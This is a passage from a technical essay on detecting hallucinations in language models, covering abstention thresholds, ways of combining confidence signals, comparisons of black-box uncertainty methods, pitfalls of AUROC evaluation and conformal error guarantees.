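As expected, the outside threshold produced fewer and more accurate answers as $t$ rose. At $t = 0.5$, it scored clearly higher than the instruction, mainly because it left fewer questions unanswered. At 0.75, the two scores were too close to separate, and at 0.9 the difference was small.

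The advantage depended on the labelled questions resembling the new ones. Moon calibrated the threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. At $t = 0.75$, the program scored lower than both the instruction and a system that always abstained. Calibration on the trivia questions had evidently made it accept the models' answers too readily.

Larger models also have trouble with stated thresholds. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o answered four-option questions and was told to ask for help if its confidence was below a given level. According to Moon, it declined to answer 47% of the questions when that level was 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the rule should have answered every question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) likewise found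 in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that several frontier models did not adjust how often they abstained when the stated penalty for errors changed.

These results seem to conflict with the instruction's success in Hintsanen's test, probably in large part because the tasks differed. Hintsanen's models were given a context to read, and checking whether a short text contains an answer is easier than judging whether an answer from memory is correct. An instruction may therefore work well for questions about supplied documents but poorly as a way to set an acceptable error rate. The gate's threshold can't set an error rate either, because a support deficit of 0.55 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of error.

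*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes how to choose a threshold based on the error rate a developer will accept among the answers shown. The method measures the error rate at each candidate threshold on a set of labelled questions and calculates an upper limit that allows for chance. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose upper limit is still acceptable. The method works with any uncertainty score, so a developer could use it to replace the 0.55 threshold.

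To be 95% sure that the error rate at one fixed threshold is below 5%, a developer needs at least 59 accepted answers with no errors, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Hintsanen had only 50 questions, which would have been too few even if all of them had passed the gate without an error.

### The cost of one answer

Hintsanen says the combined system makes about $6K + 4$ calls to the model per question, where $K$ is the number of samples. With three samples, that is 22 calls. However, the calls the paper lists add up to only seven: three samples, two paraphrase probes, one answer for the gate and one answer with the instruction.

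If the program draws $K$ samples for the original question and for each of the two rewordings, then with the two final answers it makes $3K + 2$ calls, or 11 when $K = 3$. The formula, $6K + 4$, gives exactly twice as many, so perhaps the program runs the whole procedure twice, but this is a guess.

The difference affects the cost of running the system. If each call includes a document of 3,000 tokens, 22 calls process 66,000 tokens of documents for one question, seven calls process 21,000, and one call with the instruction alone processes 3,000. If an abstention under the instruction is final, the program can avoid some calls by asking the instructed model first and computing the support deficit only if it answers. For a model that declines 40% of questions, this would lower the average from 22 calls per question to about 14.

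Hintsanen considers the expense of the extra calls justified in medicine, law and finance but not in casual conversation. That would be reasonable if the calls prevented serious errors, but in this test they prevented none for the two GPT-4o models and at most a net one in 50 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The test questions also didn't come from those fields.

### What would count against the design

Hintsanen presents the results as a proof of concept and lists as limitations the small number of questions, their artificial construction, the single model family and the simple word-overlap measures. The score gives the three signals equal weights, and Hintsanen suggests learning the weights from data instead. A 2026 workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted an earlier version of the paper, but no one seems to have published an independent replication.

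The paper also states in advance which results would undermine its claims. One is a larger test in which the combined system hallucinates no less than the instruction alone, which would mean the gate adds nothing. This already happened with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but those results aren't a fair test, because neither model hallucinated with the instruction alone and the gate had nothing to improve. A better test would use questions on which the instruction often fails and the sources don't conflict.

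Another criterion is whether the pattern holds when the instruction is reworded, since the test used only one version. Some change is likely. When Moon reworded the scoring rule without changing the threshold, one version led to abstention on 35% of questions and another on 10%. Moon also reports that in tests by Zong, Li and colleagues (*I-CALM*, 2026), an explicit "I don't know" instruction made Llama 3 8B stop answering most questions. A different wording could therefore make the gate look more or less useful.

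Hintsanen also proposes a test at temperature zero. All three samples would then normally be identical, so $A$ would be 1 for every answer and the system would answer whenever $P + C$ was at least 0.35. If the gate worked just as well, the repeated samples would be a waste of money. The test would also show how well the gate would work on commercial models that ignore the temperature setting and vary little between samples.

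To reduce needless abstentions, the paper suggests letting the gate overrule the instruction when the support deficit is very low. This could bring back the errors that the instruction prevents, because a model that always takes the same side in a conflict between sources can have a deficit close to zero. The gate would then overrule the instruction in the cases that need it most. The paper also suggests abstaining on answerable questions only when both mechanisms agree, but the system would need to know beforehand which questions are answerable, which is what it is trying to determine.

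## Other ways to combine signals, and what comparisons show

Hintsanen's score gives sampling agreement, paraphrase stability and citation coverage equal weight. Other developers combine different signals, choose the weights from data, or run checks that need little compute before those that need more. Whether a combination beats a single good signal depends mainly on whether its signals are wrong about the same answers.

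### Why overlapping errors matter

Suppose each signal measures how reliable an answer is, plus some random error, and all three signals are equally noisy. If the errors of any two signals have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average, as a share of one signal's variance, is

$$\frac{1+2\rho}{3}$$

Averaging cuts the variance to 33% if the errors are independent, but only to 87% if they correlate at 0.8.

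Agreement and stability probably overlap more with each other than with citation coverage, because both are measured by querying the same model and its tendencies affect both. Citation coverage also depends on an outside text. The next table assumes that the errors in agreement and stability correlate at 0.8 and that neither correlates with the error in citation coverage.

| Signals in the average | Remaining error variance |
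|---|---|
| Any one signal | 100% |
| Agreement and stability | 90% |
| All three, equal weights | 51% |
| Agreement and citation coverage | 50% |
| All three, best weights (about 26%, 26% and 47%) | 47% |

Under these assumptions, adding paraphrase stability to an equal average of sampling agreement and citation coverage makes the score very slightly worse. The best weighting puts nearly half the weight on citation coverage. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and real signals also differ in how noisy they are.

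Averaging also can't remove an error that all the signals share, such as the outdated ticket price in the museum's leaflet.

The same reasoning applies to detectors that output only yes or no. Suppose two detectors each catch 70% of wrong answers and flag 10% of right ones, and 10% of all answers are wrong.

| Rule | Wrong answers caught | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
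|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| Flag if either does, independent errors | 91% | 19% | 35% |
| Flag if both do, independent errors | 49% | 1% | 84% |
| Flag if either does, same wrong answers missed | 70% | 19% | 29% |
| Flag if both do, same wrong answers missed | 70% | 1% | 89% |

In the last two rows, the detectors miss the same wrong answers but their false alarms are still independent. Accepting a flag from either detector roughly doubles the false alarms without catching more wrong answers than one detector alone. Requiring both to flag an answer keeps every detection and removes most of the false alarms.

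Agreement and stability are likely to miss the same self-consistent errors, so it makes sense to require both to be low before flagging an answer. A contradiction between the answer and its source can justify a flag by itself, as can a conflicting answer from a second model that makes different mistakes.

### Fixed weights and tuned weights

BSDetector, which Chen and Mueller introduced in 2023, combines sampling agreement with the model's opinion of its own answer:

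$$c = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,r$$

The agreement score $s$ measures how well further samples match the original answer, using both exact matches and an entailment classifier's probability of contradiction. The score $r$ comes from prompting the same model to classify the answer as "correct" (1), "not sure" (0.5) or "incorrect" (0).

If $s$ is 0.6 for the answer that the theatre opened in 1911, the confidence is 0.72 when the model labels the answer correct and 0.42 when it labels it incorrect. The fixed weights make agreement count much more than the model's label. An answer with perfect agreement gets 0.70 even if the model labels it incorrect, which is more than the 0.65 for an answer labelled correct with an agreement score of 0.5.

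Weights can also be fitted to data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) presents UQLM, a free software package that calculates many confidence scores and combines them in a weighted average. A developer supplies answers graded right or wrong, and the package searches for the weights that give the highest AUROC, then for the threshold that gives the highest $F_1$. It can also choose the weights and threshold together.

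In this test, $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that are right and the share of right answers that the system accepts. Bouchard and Chauhan used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and drew 15 extra responses to each question. The table gives their results for answers by Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Dataset | Best single black-box score | Tuned combination |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.58 | 0.62 |
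| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| AI2-ARC (school science) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| NQ-Open (Google searches) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| PopQA (famous and obscure subjects) | 0.53 | 0.49 |

The combination did better than the best single score on one dataset, equalled it on two and did worse on three. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that the combination typically surpasses its components. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the combination, because the middle column shows the best of six scores on each dataset, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which score that would be. But the best score was always one of the two that use an entailment classifier, and a developer who always picked one of these, semantic entropy, would have had the best single score on four of the six datasets.

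The high $F_1$ values also need to be compared with a baseline that accepts every answer. Gemini answered about 70% of the SVAMP questions correctly, so the baseline $F_1$ there would be 0.82. On NQ-Open, where 28% of the answers were right, it would be 0.44. The best single score raised this to 0.57 by accepting about 35% of the answers, roughly half of which were right.

Limited data also makes tuning harder. Bouchard and Chauhan tried logistic regression, a standard way to learn weights for a yes-or-no outcome, but it performed worse than most of the individual scores. Learned weights may also fail on new kinds of questions. Althoubi found that a combination of six signals gave no improvement outside the domain it was trained on.

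### Using the confidence that a model states

A user can ask a model to score its confidence in an answer. These scores are often too high, so two recent methods check them against other evidence.

DiNCo compares the stated confidence in an answer with the stated confidence in alternative answers. Suppose a model's stated confidence that the theatre opened in 1911 is 90%, but its stated confidence is also 80% for 1913 and 30% for 1921. These figures can't all be right, since they add up to 200%. DiNCo divides the 90% by 200% to get 0.45, then averages the result with sampling agreement. If agreement is 0.6, the final confidence is 0.53.

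An entailment classifier sets the weight of each rival. "October 1911" would get almost no weight, because it doesn't contradict 1911. If the list contained both "1913" and "in 1913", each would get about half the usual weight, so the same date wouldn't count twice.

SteerConf asks the question several times with instructions that push the model towards more or less caution. It multiplies three quantities:

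$$c = \mu \times \frac{1}{1+\sigma/\mu} \times v$$

Here $\mu$ is the average stated confidence, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $v$ is the share of responses that give the most common answer. If five prompts produce confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers match, the score is $0.80 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 = 0.54$. Because the formula multiplies, one very low value makes the whole score low, whereas in Hintsanen's average two high values can outweigh it.

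SteerConf measures something close to paraphrase stability, but it varies the instruction instead of the question. Neither method uses evidence from outside the model. Both would score a misconception close to 1 if the model repeated it with full confidence under every instruction and gave no credit to any alternative.

### Running cheap checks first

A system can combine signals without computing all of them for every answer. It can give each answer a quick check and use a thorough one only if the quick check raises doubts.

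Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The quick check uses one model call per answer and flags 90 of the wrong answers and 225 of the 900 right ones. The thorough check uses ten calls per answer and flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Running the thorough check on only the 315 answers flagged by the quick check brings the total to 4,150 calls, compared with 10,000 for running it on every answer. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the combination flags 63 wrong answers instead of 70, and about 23 right answers instead of 90.

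The system withholds an answer only if both checks flag it, so this arrangement is a form of the "both" rule that takes less computation. But no later check can catch an error that the quick check misses. Sampling agreement is therefore a risky choice for the quick check, because it misses every self-consistent error.

When the answer comes with documents, an entailment check against them is a better first step. It needs no further answers from the model, and its errors are less likely to coincide with the model's. If the check finds no support, the system can draw samples, search for more evidence or query another model.

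### A comparison of 24 methods

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 ways of estimating confidence from a model's text. The models tested were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two open Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. The questions came from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, which are open-ended, and from a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

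Each test used 500 questions, with another 50 set aside for tuning. Methods that rely on repeated sampling drew five responses at temperature 1. GPT-5.1 graded the open answers against a reference, and a program graded the multiple-choice ones. The table shows average AUROCs for some of the methods.

| Method | Open questions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.783 | – |
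| SPUQ | 0.776 | – |
| BSDetector | 0.776 | – |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | – |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Stated probabilities, one response | 0.771 | 0.795 |
| Stated probabilities, five responses | 0.825 | 0.844 |
| T3 | – | 0.858 |

For the two rows of stated probabilities, the model lists several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1. On open questions, the list also includes "none of the above". A single response did about as well as semantic entropy with five samples, and averaging five responses did about as well as SteerConf.

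Combining signals therefore helped in some cases but not others. BSDetector adds the model's assessment of its own answer to sampling agreement, yet it did no better than SelfCheckGPT, which uses agreement alone. The methods that did best on open questions make the model compare several candidate answers or state its confidence more than once. Wang and Zhang likewise conclude that comparing candidates is generally effective and that no method is best in every setting.

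SteerConf led on open questions, but T3 did better on multiple choice. In T3, the model writes an argument for every option, then is shown all the arguments and gives probabilities. Its AUROC of 0.858 is high for questions about common misconceptions, but the options in this version of the questions include the right answer. An open question comes with no such list, and the model may never generate the right answer as a candidate.

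SteerConf's scores also depend on how a model reacts to instructions. GPT-5-mini became far too cautious when told to be as unconfident as possible. On CoQA, where it was nearly always right, its stated confidence and its accuracy differed by 44 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for SPUQ.

### Where rewording helped

SPUQ's results follow a clear pattern that its average doesn't show. The most direct comparison is with semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU). Both methods use embeddings to measure how similar answers are, but SEU uses five answers to the original question, while SPUQ uses answers to the original question and four rewordings. SPUQ also compares every answer with the displayed one, while SEU compares all the pairs. Each table cell gives SPUQ's AUROC, with SEU's in brackets.

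| Dataset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.836 (0.787) | 0.845 (0.817) | 0.747 (0.742) | 0.786 (0.718) |
| HotpotQA | 0.762 (0.759) | 0.802 (0.783) | 0.812 (0.788) | 0.807 (0.764) |
| CoQA | 0.705 (0.764) | 0.728 (0.732) | 0.765 (0.770) | 0.716 (0.763) |

SPUQ did better for all four models on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, by 0.03 on average, and worse for all four on CoQA, also by 0.03. CoQA questions belong to a conversation about a passage, and many are as short as "Where?" Such questions are hard to reword without changing their meaning, which could explain why SPUQ did worse on them, although Wang and Zhang didn't test this. A developer could try rewording for standalone questions and plain resampling for follow-up questions.

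Individual AUROC estimates are imprecise. For example, GPT-5-mini answered around 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, so its AUROC there depends on roughly 30 wrong answers and has a standard error of about 0.05. The consistent direction of the gaps across models is better evidence than the size of any one gap.

### The same detectors on other tasks

Most of that comparison uses short questions. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets that also include summaries, mathematics, code and instructions to software tools. They used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families and drew five extra responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and they excluded the abstentions.

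The next table compares two ways of measuring sampling agreement. "Entailment" is SelfCheckGPT's entailment variant, and "words" measures how similar the samples' wording is.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, entailment | Llama 3.1 8B, words | Qwen3-8B, entailment | Qwen3-8B, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
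| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Arithmetic | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| University-level theorems | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Computer code | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Entailment did better than word similarity on ordinary prose, but on theorem problems it was close to chance, while word similarity still worked fairly well. Entailment classifiers mostly learn from everyday sentences, so they may not detect that two formulas conflict. The best measure of agreement therefore depends on the kind of text.

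Access to a model's internals didn't guarantee better detection. For Llama 3.2 3B, the average AUROC was 0.661 for black-box detectors, 0.665 for those that read token probabilities and 0.659 for those that read internal states. But individual detectors varied widely. The best one that reads internal states reached 0.755, well above 0.693 for the best black-box detector.

On the same model, asking once for a stated confidence gave 0.580, compared with 0.679 to 0.693 for three measures of sampling agreement. In Wang and Zhang, the simplest version of stated confidence, a single number after some reasoning, also did worse than semantic entropy. Stated confidence did well there only when the model had to divide it among several candidates or when the program averaged several responses.

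Semantic entropy performed much worse in OpenHalDet than in Wang and Zhang's comparison. Its average AUROC on questions was 0.59 for Qwen3-8B in OpenHalDet, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across the models and datasets in Wang and Zhang's comparison. The models, questions and implementations all differ, so a method's AUROC in one study is a poor guide to its performance in another.

The lowest scores in OpenHalDet are also doubtful. None of the more than 500 AUROC values in its main results is below 0.5, although dozens are within 0.05 of it. A detector with no skill should score below 0.5 about half the time. The program may have reversed a detector's scores whenever that improved the result, which would make weak detectors look slightly useful.

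Li and colleagues also found that methods that generate extra responses always took more computing time than those that reuse a single response, but weren't always more accurate. The extra computing time improved accuracy more on reasoning and code than on question answering.

### An experiment that is missing

None of the 24 methods that Wang and Zhang tested compares an answer with a source. The black-box detectors in OpenHalDet don't either, even for summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, where the prompt includes the source. Both studies therefore show how to combine different ways of questioning a model, but they don't measure what citation coverage would add.

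Hintsanen's test included citation coverage but only compared results with and without the whole score. None of these studies removes agreement, stability and citation coverage one at a time from the same score, so none shows how much each contributes.

Such an experiment would need fairly few resources, because a program could collect the samples, the answers to reworded questions and the source checks once, then calculate all seven possible combinations from them. The questions would have to include some with good sources, some with conflicting sources and some with none, because the value of citation coverage will depend on that mix. Each answer would also need separate labels for whether it is true and whether a source supports it.

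### Why a high AUROC can mislead

A detector and a grader can share a bias. Suppose four answers are all correct, two short and two long, and the grader scores them by word overlap with a short reference. The grader may mark both long answers wrong because of their extra words. A detector that only counts words would then get a perfect AUROC, although there are no errors to detect.

Santilli and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this happens in practice. They tested seven common ways of grading answers and found that length biases distort the ranking of confidence scores. Language models acting as judges were the least biased by length, which supports their use in the two comparisons above, though they also make mistakes.

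Even random grading mistakes can noticeably lower a detector's measured AUROC when the model is rarely wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the detector has a true AUROC of 0.90. If the grader misjudges 3% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones, it labels 124 answers as wrong, 27 of which are actually right. The measured AUROC falls to about 0.81. This effect grows as the model improves, so a low AUROC for a strong model on easy questions may partly reflect grading mistakes.

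Even when a method ranks answers well on one task, a threshold chosen there also may not work on another. With Qwen3-30B, SPUQ ranked answers better on HotpotQA than on CoQA, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.73. But the average gap between its confidence and the observed accuracy was 31 percentage points on HotpotQA and 7 on CoQA. Wang and Zhang attribute the larger gap to overconfidence on hard questions, so a threshold chosen on CoQA would probably let through far more errors on HotpotQA than a developer expected. Moon's threshold failed in a similar way when the questions changed from ordinary trivia to obscure subjects.

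Training a detector doesn't solve this problem. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, trained detectors on features from inside a model and tested whether they transferred between programming, mathematics and medicine. The detectors worked on some new subjects, but how well they transferred between two subjects depended on which one they were trained on.

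A higher AUROC may not change any decision. Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers risk scores of 0.7 and 0.8, and three right answers 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.67. A second detector gives the same scores, except that the last right answer gets 0.6 instead of 0.9, which raises the AUROC to 1. If the system withholds every answer with a risk score above 0.55, it withholds the same three answers with either detector, because the detectors differ only in how they rank those three.

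### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

To choose a threshold, a developer needs reliably graded answers from the system's actual use. The questions should match the mix that users ask, and the model, prompt and number of samples should match the finished system. The developer then counts the outcomes at each possible threshold. The next table shows invented results for 400 answers, 60 of which are wrong.

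| Highest risk allowed | Answers shown | Wrong answers among them | Error rate | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 140 | 2 | 1.4% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 240 | 9 | 3.8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 320 | 24 | 7.5% | 10% |
| No limit | 400 | 60 | 15% | 18% |

For a developer who will accept an error rate of 5%, the cautious threshold is 0.1. At 0.3 the estimated error rate is acceptable, but its upper limit is above 5%. Choosing 0.1 instead of 0.3 reduces the answer rate from 60% to 35%. Grading more answers could narrow the limits and make 0.3 acceptable.

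Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes the result look better than it is, because the best score is partly due to chance. The developer should measure the final error rate on answers that weren't used to choose the threshold, or apply a statistical correction for the number of thresholds tried.

When the costs of mistakes are known, they can set the threshold directly. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong, $c_w$ the cost of showing a wrong answer and $c_a$ the cost of withholding a right one. Showing the answer is cheaper on average if

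$$p < \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_w}$$

If showing a wrong answer is ten times as bad as withholding a right one, the system should show only answers with less than a 9% chance of being wrong. This rule works only if the estimated probability $p$ is well calibrated, and a raw agreement score usually isn't.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods choose a threshold so that a stated error limit holds without any assumption about how good the score is. One version limits the share of wrong answers that reach the user. The developer takes $n$ wrong answers from the labelled set, sorts them by risk score and finds the one in position

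$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$$

counting from the lowest risk, where $\alpha$ is the limit and the brackets mean rounding down. The system shows a new answer only if its risk is below the score in that position.

With 99 wrong answers and a limit of 10%, $k$ is 10. If a new wrong answer comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of scoring below the tenth-lowest of the 99.

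The guarantee is that the system shows, on average, at most 10% of the model's wrong answers. Wrong answers can still make up more than 10% of what the user sees. If the model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, the system shows about 50 of those wrong answers. If the score is weak and only 100 of the 500 right answers pass as well, a third of the answers shown are wrong. Even a random score satisfies the guarantee, because the system then withholds about 90% of all answers, right and wrong.

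Another version, conformal risk control, limits the number of wrong answers shown as a share of all questions, including those on which the system abstains. For $n$ labelled questions, the developer picks the most permissive threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers shown} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 199 questions and a 5% limit, the threshold may let through at most nine wrong answers. But if the system answers only 20% of questions, a 5% error rate across all questions can mean that 25% of the displayed answers are wrong.

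Both limits are averages over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of labelled answers. In the example with 99 wrong answers, the true share that passes a particular threshold typically differs from 10% by about three percentage points. The limits also don't hold for every group of questions separately, so a system could meet a 5% limit overall while making many more errors on obscure subjects. If the provider updates the model or users start to ask different questions, the guarantee no longer applies.

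The guarantee also covers only what the labels record. If the graders checked whether a document supported each answer, the method limits unsupported output but provides no guarantee about its truth.

If the risk score is one minus the vote share, every unanimous answer has a risk of zero, including self-consistent errors. When more than 10% of the wrong answers are unanimous, as they were for all three models in Wang's test on financial questions, the score in position $k$ is also zero. No answer can have a risk below zero, so a system can keep the 10% limit only by withholding every answer or showing a random selection of the unanimous ones. Adding a source check to the score can break these ties.
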